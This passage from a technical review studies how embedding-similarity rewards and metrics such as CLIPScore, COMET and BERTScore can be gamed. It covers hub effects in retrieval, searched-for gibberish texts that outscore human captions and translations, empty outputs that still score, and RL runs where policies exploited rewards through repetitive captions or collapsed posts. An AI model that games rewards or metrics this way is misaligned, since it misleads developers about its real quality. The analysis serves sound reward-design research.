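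Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, use real measurements, theory and simulation to study crowding, in which items on a popular subject push those on a rarer subject out of the results. They kept a small group of items fixed, added more and more similar competitors, and measured recall at 1 for the small group, which started out nearly perfect in every case.

| Small group | Competitors | Encoder | Recall at 1 |
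|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of duplicate questions | About 200,000 other questions | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Below 0.6 |
| 50 photographs of otters | About 12,000 of similar mammals | CLIP | Below 0.3 |
| 50 film noir plots | About 2,000 crime, thriller and action plots | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Below 0.2 |
| 100 posts on Mac hardware | About 15,000 posts on other topics | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | About 0.2 |

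These results come from real encoders, but Ashrafi and Roth did not count k-occurrences, so we can't tell how much of the drop in recall is due to hubs. Adding competitors cannot raise recall for a fixed set of queries, so only the size of the drop is informative. Even at its worst, the otter search did far better than guessing, which would find another otter about 0.4% of the time.

Their main theorem predicts a sudden collapse. Suppose each competitor has a probability $p$ of landing nearer to the query than the correct item does. A shortlist of $L$ results begins to lose the correct item when the number of competitors passes

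$$N_c=\frac{L}{p}.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $L=20$, this threshold is 20,000. If the competitors' positions are independent, the correct item is on the shortlist 99.7% of the time with 10,000 competitors, 47% with 20,000 and 2% with 30,000. The probability that the correct item ranks first is about $e^{-pN}$, where $N$ is the number of competitors, and it declines smoothly from the start. The experiments in the table measure only the first result. On the duplicate questions, recall began to fall at about 25,000 competitors and dropped below 0.6 only at about 200,000, which looks more like a gradual decline than a collapse.

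Ashrafi and Roth also simulated a system that keeps updating its embeddings from user feedback. They started with 50 film noir plots and 500 crime plots, and drew 98% of the queries from the crime plots. Apart from adding random noise, each step only moved documents towards the queries they resembled. Searches for film noir kept working for about 1,500 steps, then failed almost completely within another 500. Unlike this update rule, contrastive training also pushes mismatched texts apart, which might have prevented the collapse.

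### Hubs that do no harm

Some items should be hubs. Nielsen and colleagues found that the hubs in next-token prediction are common tokens. They tested five language models on three collections of 50,000 text fragments. Every model had at least one token that was among its ten most likely predictions for more than 10,000 fragments of each collection. Yet in all 15 combinations of model and collection, the model's top prediction was correct 5 to 11 percentage points more often when it was a hub.

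These hubs also depend on the kind of text. For Pythia on Pile10k, a varied text collection, a hub's k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the token's frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. Hubs already existed early in Pythia's training, but they were less related to word frequency, so that link apparently developed as training went on.

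The same models have harmful hubs under a different measure. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for whole fragments by Euclidean distance, the hubs were neighbours of fragments with unrelated meanings. When they compared the vectors for vocabulary entries, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces and padding symbols, and their k-occurrence did not correlate with frequency. A reward that measures distances between a language model's internal vectors would be exposed to such hubs, even though the model's predictions are not.

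Hubs can even help a search by serving as intermediate points on the way to its target. HNSW, a popular method of searching a graph of neighbouring vectors, adds sparse upper layers so that a search can cover long distances quickly. Munyampirwa and colleagues removed those layers and tested the result on 13 datasets of 1 million to 100 million vectors. Speed and accuracy were nearly the same, and peak memory use while building the index fell by 38% to 39% on two large datasets.

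The researchers propose that hubs serve the same function as the upper layers. Frequently visited vectors tended to link to one another, and on the datasets where the researchers traced searches, visits to these vectors were concentrated in the first 5 to 10% of steps. The evidence is correlational, and the pattern was weaker with cosine similarity than with Euclidean distance.

A hub's k-occurrence therefore doesn't tell us whether it is harmful. Lin and colleagues use an older distinction that helps. It splits a point's k-occurrence into good and bad parts,

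$$O_k(x)=G_k(x)+B_k(x),$$

where $G_k$ counts the neighbours to which $x$ is relevant and $B_k$ the others. If the good share, $G_k/O_k$, is lower for hubs than for other points, the hubs are lowering accuracy. The hubs in next-token prediction pass this test. The most popular MS-COCO photograph fails it. At most 5 of its 102 first places were correct by the original labels, or about 5%, whereas 30.5% of all first results were correct when Pan and colleagues tested CLIP on the same benchmark.

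The difference comes from how evenly the correct answers are spread. "The" is the next word far more often than "otter", so a good predictor has to favour it. In MS-COCO, each photograph is the labelled answer to five captions, so a photograph ranked first for more than five must be wrong for some of them. Hubs that serve as intermediate nodes in a search graph avoid this problem because a search can pass through them without returning them.

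### From search results to rewards

A search ranks stored items against a fixed query, and a reward with one reference ranks candidates against that fixed reference, so the reference corresponds to the query and the candidates to the stored items. Pan and colleagues show that their correction amounts to adding one number for the query and one for each stored item, and that the query's number can't change the ranking. Likewise, the reference bias can't change how a reward ranks candidates.

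The roles are reversed when a reward looks up the candidate's nearest references in a bank. The candidate is the query, and hub references correspond directly to the hubs that retrieval researchers count. Retrieval studies are the better guide to this fault, although their queries come from people rather than from a policy in training.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to hub candidates, because the competitors are different. A photograph library is fixed, and its photographs weren't taken to score well with an encoder. In training, the competitors are whatever the policy produces. There are fewer of them at each step, so a strong hub is less likely. If candidate biases followed a normal distribution, the largest of 5,000 would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the largest of 8 only 1.4. But the policy can move its outputs towards hubs during training.

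In search benchmarks, the correct item is always in the collection, so a hub does harm only if it outscores that item. A weak policy may produce no good answer to a prompt, and then even a mild hub can get the highest reward. Recall at 1 also ignores everything below first place, whereas the trainer uses every score, so an output that comes second because of its bias still gets more reward than it should.

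Adding common items to a search library can crowd a rare one out of the results. But under the reward that Schaffer and colleagues propose for robots, adding references to the bank can't lower any candidate's score, because the mean squared distance to the $k$ nearest references can only shrink or stay the same. A rare kind of success therefore doesn't score lower when common successes are added. However, failures may also end up closer to a reference, so a threshold that rejects them with 245 references may accept some of them with 10,000.

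## Single texts that score well against every reference

Natural hubs arise by accident, but for a reward we also need to know how high a single fixed output could score. Deguchi and colleagues searched for high-scoring fixed outputs for CLIP and, in an earlier study, for a translation metric. Both times they found meaningless texts that scored about as well as genuine work.

### One text against ten versions of CLIP

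For each of ten CLIP-type encoders, the researchers looked for one text with a high average similarity to 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. They searched for a text whose embedding was close to the average of the photographs' normalised embeddings, which is the best constant vector derived earlier. They then scored each text as a caption for 5,000 other MSCOCO photographs and 4,500 from nocaps, which includes kinds of object missing from MSCOCO's captions. The texts are strings of word fragments and symbols that describe none of the images.

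The table gives average CLIPScores for the human captions written for each image and for the single text. "Won" is the share of images on which the single text scored higher than the human caption.

| Encoder | MSCOCO, human | MSCOCO, text | Won | nocaps, human | nocaps, text | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 0.758 | 0.814 | 71.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 54.7% | 0.623 | 0.622 | 49.5% |
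| OpenAI ViT-L/14-336 | 0.654 | 0.701 | 67.7% | 0.631 | 0.663 | 62.6% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 60.1% | 0.740 | 0.729 | 44.3% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9% | 0.759 | 0.716 | 35.4% |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 58.2% | 0.714 | 0.680 | 38.4% |
| DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 76.6% | 0.712 | 0.737 | 56.8% |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 83.9% | 0.837 | 0.841 | 51.1% |
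| DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 0.841 | 0.814 | 41.1% |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1% | 0.623 | 0.628 | 51.8% |

The text scored higher on average than the human captions with all ten encoders on MSCOCO and with five on nocaps. Greater accuracy did not protect an encoder, since the text's win rate on MSCOCO was highest with DFN5B ViT-H/14-378, which agrees unusually well with human judgments of captions. A different training loss did not help either. SigLIP 2's loss treats each image–caption pair separately, but the text still averaged 0.406 on MSCOCO with this encoder, compared with 0.381 for the human captions.

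The four-part identity shows how a meaningless text can score well against every reference. For ViT-B/32, the text's average cosine is 0.34, compared with 0.30 for human captions. If the earlier estimate of 0.15 for a caption paired with a random image applies to this encoder, a human caption gains about 0.15 by describing its image, while the meaningless text gains about 0.19 from candidate bias alone.

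Higher scores may be possible, since the text reached only half of the 0.69 estimated earlier for the ideal vector. For LAION's ViT-g/14, the researchers' older search method found a text that averaged 0.767 on MSCOCO, compared with 0.747 for the newer method.

The spread of the scores does not help detect such a text. With ViT-B/32, the text's scores ranged from 0.40 to 1.05, and their standard deviation was 0.08, the same as for human captions. The texts for several encoders contain "photo" or "photographer", and Deguchi and colleagues suspect that such words were common in the training captions.

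### The same texts in a search collection

The researchers also added one copy of the text to a collection of captions, then searched the collection using images as queries. The table gives the share of images for which the first result was a correct caption.

| Encoder | MSCOCO, before and after | Flickr30k, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 50.5% → 44.2% | 78.0% → 70.0% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14-336 | 57.0% → 52.4% | 87.6% → 76.5% |
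| LAION ViT-g/14 | 64.7% → 59.7% | 91.4% → 88.6% |
| DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 70.4% → 41.1% | 92.2% → 63.4% |
| AltCLIP | 57.9% → 50.4% | 85.5% → 69.6% |

As a control, they added a random caption from the training data instead. With ViT-B/32 on MSCOCO, the share stayed at 50.5%, even with 1,000 copies of the caption. The losses in the table therefore come from where the text lies in the embedding space, not from the extra entry.

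These losses are smaller than one might expect from the win rates. The ViT-B/32 text outscored the human caption on 78.6% of MSCOCO images, but it displaced only about one in eight of the correct first results. To come first in a search, the text has to beat the best match in the whole collection, which is harder than beating one caption written for the image.

The paper leaves part of the difference unexplained. When the researchers added 1,000 copies of the text, the share of correct captions among the first 1,000 results fell from 99.0% to 52.2%. Any caption that scores below the text drops out of those results, so at least 52.2% of the correct captions must have outscored it. But a win rate of 78.6% means that only about 21% did. This discrepancy is a reason for some caution about the exact win rates.

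### A translation metric

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, had already done something similar with COMET, a widely used measure of translation quality. For a source sentence $x$, a candidate translation $h$ and a reference translation $y$, COMET computes

$$S(h;x,y)=s\big(f(x),f(h),f(y)\big),$$

where $f$ is an encoder and $s$ is a small network trained to predict human ratings. COMET is therefore not a plain distance, and the results above about cosines and mean vectors do not carry over to it directly.

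The researchers fitted one text per language pair to data from WMT 2023, an annual translation competition, and tested it on 997 sentences from WMT 2024. They compared it with the translation model M2M100, which translated each sentence separately. The table gives COMET scores multiplied by 100, with standard deviations in brackets, and chrF scores, which measure how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

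| Candidate | English–Japanese, COMET | chrF | English–German, COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 (15.4) | 21.4 | 66.0 (16.7) | 46.6 |
| Single text | 79.1 (6.9) | 2.7 | 67.8 (6.6) | 12.6 |
| Fluent single text | 61.3 (7.8) | 4.2 | 46.6 (5.0) | 16.3 |
| Best vector found, with no text | 91.1 (4.8) | – | 97.1 (1.5) | – |

The single text scored higher than M2M100, a real translation system, in both languages. Its scores were also more consistent. Its lowest score on any Japanese test sentence was 42.5, compared with 14.7 for M2M100.

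M2M100 is a weak baseline, though. The version tested has only 418 million parameters, and the best system in the 2023 English–Japanese competition scored 88.2. The text scored 83.1 on that year's sentences, ahead of six of the 16 systems listed, but the researchers had fitted it to those sentences. A high score can still matter because, as Deguchi and colleagues point out, the WMT 2024 organisers used automatic scores, including COMET, to choose which systems human raters would assess.

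COMET's scores for ordinary translations depend heavily on the reference, so single texts that score well against every reference are exceptions. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports that replacing the reference lowered the average score on 6,902 examples from 0.88 to 0.45, while replacing the source sentence lowered it only to 0.84.

### Empty, shuffled and noisy inputs

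Some outputs earn a score without any search. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored three kinds of worthless translation with the same version of COMET: an empty line, a fluent human sentence on an unrelated subject, and such a sentence with its words shuffled.

| Candidate | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
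| Real translation system | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Empty | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Unrelated but fluent | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Unrelated and shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

Human raters would give an empty translation 0, but COMET gives it more than 0.33. This rarely affects comparisons between good systems. Across eight language pairs, an empty line outscored the real system's translation for only 21 of 12,861 sentences. It matters more for a weak policy. For both language pairs with English as the target, an empty line scored higher on average than an unrelated fluent sentence, so a policy whose outputs are unrelated to the source could raise its score by outputting empty lines.

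A translation into the wrong language can still score well. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced Russian translations with Ukrainian ones, the average score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. They recommend setting the score to zero for empty or wrong-language output and checking the rest with a metric that compares strings.

Later work finds some of the same problems in newer metrics. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that COMET and MetricX-24, another trained metric, often gave implausible scores to empty, copied or unrelated translations. Its own metric, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, scored empty translations close to zero. *REBEAL* (2026) corrupted human translations in seven ways and found that the corrupted version outscored the clean one 7% of the time with the largest MetricX-24 model and 8% with xCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of COMET.

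The rate for BERTScore was 15%, almost entirely because it scored the corrupted version higher in 95% of cases where a name was swapped. Its error rate on the other corruptions was close to zero. In this test, BERTScore did well at rejecting obviously bad text, and its main weakness was the near-copy with one wrong detail described earlier.

Images can also score well without matching the caption. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on images that a model had edited to match a caption. The edited images had an average cosine similarity of 0.303 with their captions, compared with 0.274 for the unedited originals. Random noise averaged 0.203, about two thirds of the edited images' score.

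When Ganz and Elad blended noise into the edited images, CLIP's scores rose and stayed above the clean image's score until the blending weight reached about 0.45. (The paper's formula makes this weight the share of the image, but its description of the results only makes sense if it is the share of noise.) A reward that uses CLIP to compare generated images with a prompt could therefore favour somewhat noisy images over clean ones.

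### Would a fluency filter catch these texts?

The highest-scoring texts in both studies look like gibberish. A language model could flag them because it would assign them very low probability. Deguchi and colleagues agree but reply that checking every text takes a lot of computation, and that a strict filter would also discard genuine text full of technical terms or new words. They add that their fluent COMET texts would be harder to filter out.

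The fluent texts score far lower. They came out 10 points below M2M100 in Japanese and 19 points below it in German, so a fluency filter would have removed the advantage over even this small translation model. But a fluent text can still score higher than it should. On the WMT 2023 English–German sentences, unrelated fluent sentences averaged 37.3, the single fluent text 46.9 and M2M100 66.0. The fluent text's score is thus about a third of the way from that of an unrelated sentence to that of a real translation.

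Better fluent texts may exist, since the researchers searched for them much less thoroughly. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence for another trained metric, BLEURT. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, they report a nearly fluent German hotel review that scored between 0.83 and 0.90 against three unrelated references. A translation model trained on BLEURT produced the review, without any search for such texts.

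Comparing strings would be a simpler check for translations. The English–Japanese text has a chrF score of 2.7, far below M2M100's 21.4. In *単一のhubテキストがCLIPを壊す*, a talk on the CLIP study, Deguchi (2026) recalls that reviewers of the COMET paper raised this objection and that it was serious. It was one reason the team turned to CLIP, where the reference is an image, so there are no strings to compare. A reward with a written reference can use the check, but a strict version would also penalise good paraphrases, which a similarity reward should accept.

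### Deliberate search and imperfect transfer

Nobody would write these texts by chance. Finding the one for ViT-B/32 took about three and a half hours on eight GPUs. The researchers' older, less effective search method produced a text that averaged 0.732 on MSCOCO with this encoder, below the human captions, and won on 39.1% of images, compared with 78.6% for the newer method's text.

The difference between natural and constructed hubs is even larger for images. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a deliberately altered image ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, about 200 times as many as the most popular natural photograph. The scores of constructed hubs therefore show what scores are possible with an encoder, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary outputs receive.

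Milder hubs turn up without anyone searching for them. Deguchi says the idea came from building a database for searching a language model's training text, where the same unexplained entries kept appearing near the top whatever the query. Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring outputs, though much less directly, and whether it finds outputs like these is a separate question.

The texts also lose some of their advantage on new data. The text for DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 scored 1.023 on MSCOCO but 0.814 on nocaps, while human captions scored about 0.84 on both. The COMET text for English–Japanese scored 60.7 to 63.4 on three other language pairs, below M2M100 each time. It held up well within one language pair, losing 4 points from the 2023 sentences to the 2024 sentences, while M2M100 lost 7.

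Transfer to a different encoder is less predictable. Zhang and colleagues tested altered images on encoders they had not used to make the images. The images ranked first for about 76% of captions with two of these encoders, but for 0.2% or fewer with the other two.

Imperfect transfer is a weaker objection for rewards than for public benchmarks. During training, the encoder stays the same and the prompts usually come from one collection, so an output that exploits that combination does not have to work anywhere else. Because transfer is imperfect, a second, unrelated encoder could help expose such an output.

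### Comparing like with like

Neither study by Deguchi and colleagues tested the most common kind of similarity reward, a plain cosine between two texts. Some evidence suggests that a written reference does not rule out the problem. *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring* (2022) reports that a simple trigger string scored higher on BERTScore than any automatic summariser, although BERTScore matches individual tokens rather than comparing whole texts.

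Zhang and colleagues offer a reason to expect more resistance when both embeddings come from the same kind of input. In ImageBind, an encoder for several kinds of input, an image and its correct caption have an average cosine of only 0.311. The centre of the captions has an average cosine of 0.454 with the individual captions, so an image close to that centre can easily score higher than the correct one. (The earlier formula predicts a similar value, 0.47, which is the square root of the average cosine between two random captions, 0.219.) A text close to the centre would instead have to score higher than paraphrases of the reference, which should score well above 0.454.

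Their image-to-image test supports this. They added one altered image to a collection of 200 bird photographs, one per species, and used 5,724 other photographs as search queries. With ImageBind, the altered image ranked first for only 5.5% of the queries but in the top ten for 87.7%. A text that behaved similarly under a text-to-text reward would score below a good answer but above most poor ones, which could be enough for training to push a policy that gives poor answers toward producing it.

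## What training against a similarity reward does to these errors

Training reinforces the outputs that score highest. A high score can come from a good match with the reference or from a large candidate bias, so training tends to raise both. The share of the gain that comes from bias depends on how much the bias varies among the model's outputs.

### Choosing the best of a hundred

The simplest case is to sample 100 answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is $S=M+B$, where the match quality $M$ and the candidate bias $B$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the best of 100 scores averages 3.55. The expected bias of an answer with score $S$ is

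$$E[B\mid S]=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_B^2}\,S,$$

which is $S/2$ when the variances are equal. The winner therefore has an expected match of 1.77 and an expected bias of 1.77. Half of the expected gain in score is bias, and the match improves by 71% of what choosing on match alone would have achieved. If the standard deviation of the bias were half that of the match, the bias would account for a fifth of the gain.

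In this model, bias makes a larger sample less effective, but a larger sample still always improves the expected match. The expected match would fall only if the very highest scores came mainly from bias. For example, suppose ordinary outputs have no bias, but one output in 1,000 is a hub, and hubs outscore all ordinary outputs but have an average match of 0.

| Answers sampled | Chance that a hub wins | Expected match of the winner |
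|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, the expected true quality either moves in one direction as the sample grows or reverses direction exactly once. The peak in the table is one such reversal.

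Reinforcement learning repeats the selection, and each round samples from a model that the previous round has changed. An output that was one in 1,000 at the start can become common. Candidate bias is also easier to learn than match. Suppose an update shifts the embeddings of all the model's answers by the same small vector $\delta$, whatever the prompt. If the reference for prompt $p$ is $m+v_p$, the average reward changes by

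$$\frac1N\sum_p (m+v_p)\cdot\delta=m\cdot\delta,$$

because the $v_p$ average to zero. A habit that has the same effect on every answer can therefore raise the average reward only through the shared direction. A better match requires a different change for each prompt.

### What group normalisation removes

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and turns their rewards $r_i$ into advantages, which determine how strongly the trainer raises or lowers the probability of each response. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, give the group-normalised advantage as

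$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. With one fixed reference and a plain cosine, the four-part identity gives

$$A_i=\frac{\big(m\cdot u_i-\overline{m\cdot u}\big)+\big(u_i\cdot v-\overline{u\cdot v}\big)}{\sigma_r}.$$

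The constant and the reference bias cancel, just as they have no effect on the ranking of candidates, but the candidate bias stays.

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ creates a separate problem when the rewards are close together. Early in the training of Krishnan and Evans's post-writing model, a group of eight posts had rewards from 0.21 to 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.072. Between steps 80 and 100, another group had rewards from 0.35 to 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.013. A post that scored 0.02 above its group's mean would have had an advantage of 0.28 in the first group and 1.51 in the second. If that difference of 0.02 was noise or bias, the trainer would have reinforced it about five times as strongly in the second group as in the first.

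The bias can also come to dominate the advantages as the model improves. Suppose that within a group, the match has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the bias has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two are uncorrelated, the bias accounts for 4% of the variance of the advantages. Once the model answers consistently well and the standard deviation of the match falls to 0.01, the bias accounts for 80%.

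In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) describe clustered rewards within groups as a cause of near-zero updates. But dividing by any non-zero $\sigma_r$ rescales the spread to 1, so the formula implies that clustering has this effect only if the rewards are identical or the software has a cut-off. Otherwise, the advantages stay as large as before but are a weaker guide to quality. A cut-off helps only if it is high enough. Krishnan and Evans set advantages to zero when $\sigma_r$ is below $10^{-6}$, which catches identical outputs but not groups like the second one. They also clip advantages at 3 and −3, but this has no effect with eight responses because no advantage can then exceed $\sqrt7\approx2.65$.

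### Where the offset still matters

The cancellation requires a fixed reference, so it fails under the weighted maximum that Krishnan and Evans use, where two posts in the same group can match old posts with different weights.

Thresholds also depend on the offset. Suppose a developer gives credit for any cosine above 0.5. With Multilingual E5-large, for which Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.71 between random texts, almost any output would pass. With all-MiniLM-L6, where the average was 0.02, a random text would almost never pass. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on Tibetan, avoid a universal threshold. They set $\tau$ to the similarity that counts as minimally adequate after a short initial round of supervised training, and pay

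$$R_{\text{sim}}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

for a cosine of $s$. Group normalisation undoes the rescaling for groups in which every response is above $\tau$. If every response is below it, they all get zero and this part of the reward teaches the model nothing.

PPO usually subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group mean. This removes most of each prompt's offset once the prediction is accurate. Without a baseline, a constant offset still doesn't change the average update in a one-step task, but it makes individual updates noisier.

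In tasks with many steps, an offset can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot receives a reward at every step equal to the cosine similarity between the current image and the instruction, unrelated images score 0.15, and success ends the episode with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that never finishes collects a return of $0.15/(1-0.99)=15$, far more than it would get by succeeding.

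When a developer adds several rewards together, their offsets cancel within a group, but the reward with the largest spread dominates. If half the responses pass a yes-or-no check, that check has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its variance is 625 times that of a similarity reward with a standard deviation of 0.02. Once all responses pass, the check has no spread, and the small differences in similarity decide everything. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Multi-GRPO that normalises each reward separately before adding them:

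$$A_i=\sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}.$$

This stops one reward from dominating another, but it also gives a similarity reward full weight in groups where differences in that reward are mostly noise.

### Text models

Plashchinsky trained GPT-2 models on five small tasks with PPO, using only the cosine reward and 100,000 outputs per task. The reward rose substantially on four tasks, reaching 0.7 or 0.8 for antonyms, for example, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for copying a text. On the fifth, rewriting a positive sentence as a negative one, the reward quickly reached about 0.4 and stayed there. Meanwhile, the entropy of the model's outputs fell towards zero, meaning that the model gave nearly the same answer each time it got the same prompt.

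The model may have found one sentence that suits every prompt. The best constant answer scores $\|m\|$ on average, so with $\alpha=1$ it could reach 0.4 if random pairs of reference sentences had a cosine of 0.16. That is plausible for a collection of negative first-person sentences. But low entropy doesn't show that answers to different prompts were alike. Scoring each answer against the references for other prompts would show whether they were, because a constant answer would score almost as well against those.

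The encoder's insensitivity to sentiment is a less likely explanation. If it rated opposites as highly as the encoders in Cao's negation tests did, repeating the positive prompt would have scored far above 0.4. The model seems to have converged on a pattern before finding even that exploit. In the copying task, which used the same encoder and model size, the reward jumped from an early plateau to a much higher one, and entropy was still high at the end of training.

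Li and colleagues compared rewards for training language models on questions that need longer answers. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, including questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The rewards included BERTScore, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that takes the reference and the answer together and predicts a human rating. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5, and four of the researchers graded answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model wrote them.

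| Training | 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 3 billion, GPT-4 | 3 billion, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Supervised imitation of the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

Training on BERTScore made the smaller model much worse but had little effect on the larger one. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak, since the larger model's BERTScore reward rose by only 0.25. This is unconvincing because, with group normalisation, a small spread in rewards doesn't produce small updates. Length doesn't explain the larger model's result either, since its answers averaged 194 words before training on BERTScore and 180 after. Length did distort training with a fourth reward, a general reward model that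 uses no reference. Answers grew to 710 words, and the human raters gave them only 2.55.

Poor references are another possible explanation. In the last row of the table, imitating the references directly lowered GPT-4's grades to about 2.6 for both model sizes, so the references were often worse than what the models could already write. Even an encoder without hubs or a shared direction would have rewarded the models for moving towards them. PrefBERT also compares answers with references, but it learned from human ratings which differences matter. Because it differs from BERTScore in its training data and in how it processes the two texts, the comparison can't show how much of BERTScore's failure comes from the geometry of its embeddings.

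The first long run by Krishnan and Evans failed more visibly. For about 80 steps of GRPO, their half-billion-parameter model wrote varied posts. The posts then became more alike, and after step 100 all eight in a group were identical, each just the article's title and a link. GRPO can't leave this state, because every advantage is zero when the outputs are identical. Krishnan and Evans believe the model had found that identical outputs are safe because they produce no updates, but nothing in the training rewards an absence of updates. The average reward was 0.36 in both groups quoted above, so the posts became more alike without a clear gain in reward.

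The penalties for poor posts are a more likely cause. When only one of eight otherwise equal posts incurs a penalty, it gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the penalty is. After Krishnan and Evans added more penalties for repetition and lack of variety, the model began repeating its own instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60% to 75%. A shared direction is an unlikely cause, since the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had the shortest mean vector in Ren and colleagues' sample. A hub among the reference posts is a possible cause. If one successful old post was also just a headline and a link, it could have been the best match for almost any title. Recording which old post supplied each maximum similarity would test this.

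Training went much better for Zhang and colleagues. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 Tibetan–Chinese translations, then used GRPO with the embedding reward on about 90,000 more. The average similarity of its translations to the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72. BLEU, which measures word overlap and was not part of the reward, rose from 0.40 to 0.45. For Tibetan headlines, similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.64, and ROUGE-L also improved. GPT-5.2 rated these headlines better than those of a model trained with supervision on all the data 51% of the time, and rated the supervised model's better 35% of the time.

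This was a favourable case because the encoder had learned from translations in the same two languages, each output had its own reference, and the model could already write adequate Tibetan or Chinese after its initial training. The optimisation was also mild. In translation, the model trained on similarity reached a similarity of 0.72, while the fully supervised model reached 0.83 and produced translations that GPT-5.2 preferred. The reward was still far from its achievable maximum, so this run provides little evidence about what harder optimisation would do.

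### Captions that repeat what is in the picture

Training on CLIPScore does the clearest damage. Li, Peng and colleagues (*L-CLIPScore*, 2025) compressed CLIP into a smaller encoder and used it to train a captioning model on MSCOCO. They trained the model on human captions for 15 epochs, then on a reward for another 25. One reward was CIDEr, which measures how many distinctive words and phrases a caption shares with human captions. The table gives the results on test images.

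| Reward | CIDEr | L-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 114.5 | 76.3 |
| L-CLIPScore | 47.2 | 82.3 |
| L-CLIPScore that also uses human captions | 79.1 | 82.2 |
| Equal mix of CIDEr and the version with human captions | 118.7 | 77.7 |

When L-CLIPScore was the only reward, the model repeated words for visible objects and wrote ungrammatical captions. The measured reward rose by 6 points while CIDEr fell by 59%. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in captions, fell by only 9%, so the captions still mentioned mostly the right things.

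Similar failures appear in earlier work. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) reports repeated words and ungrammatical captions, and *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports repetition and a loss of logical structure.

These captions repeat objects from the image in question, so the training seems to have raised the match term by exploiting the encoder's insensitivity to grammar. Contrastive training does little to make an encoder sensitive to word order or repetition, or to negations and numbers. Hubs are an unlikely explanation, because a hub caption would score well even against unrelated images. The constant part of the cosine is also an unlikely cause, because this form of reward training compares captions of the same image. Scoring the captions against other images would show whether candidate bias grew as well.

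A change of encoder supports this account. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) describes an encoder with the same architecture as CLIP but different training. When used as a reward, it damaged syntax less than CLIP did. So the architecture can't be the whole cause, but the new training may have changed what the encoder knows as well as its geometry. More recent captioning research has turned to other kinds of reward. *CCCaption* (2026) uses separate rewards for completeness and correctness, and describes another method that scores captions by how useful they are for answering questions.

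### Agents that follow instructions

Image–text similarity can also guide an agent in a simulated world, by comparing its camera view with an instruction. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents trained only on such a reward also improved on the true task. The true reward did not fall while the measured reward kept rising, at least within the training budget, but a gap between the two persisted.

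Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found worse results in three harder settings: the survival game Crafter, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a grid world with sequences of instructions. They fine-tuned two encoders on recordings of expert play and used the encoders' similarity scores as extra rewards. Agents given these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents tended to repeat easy rewarded actions, such as moving in one direction, instead of completing harder ones.

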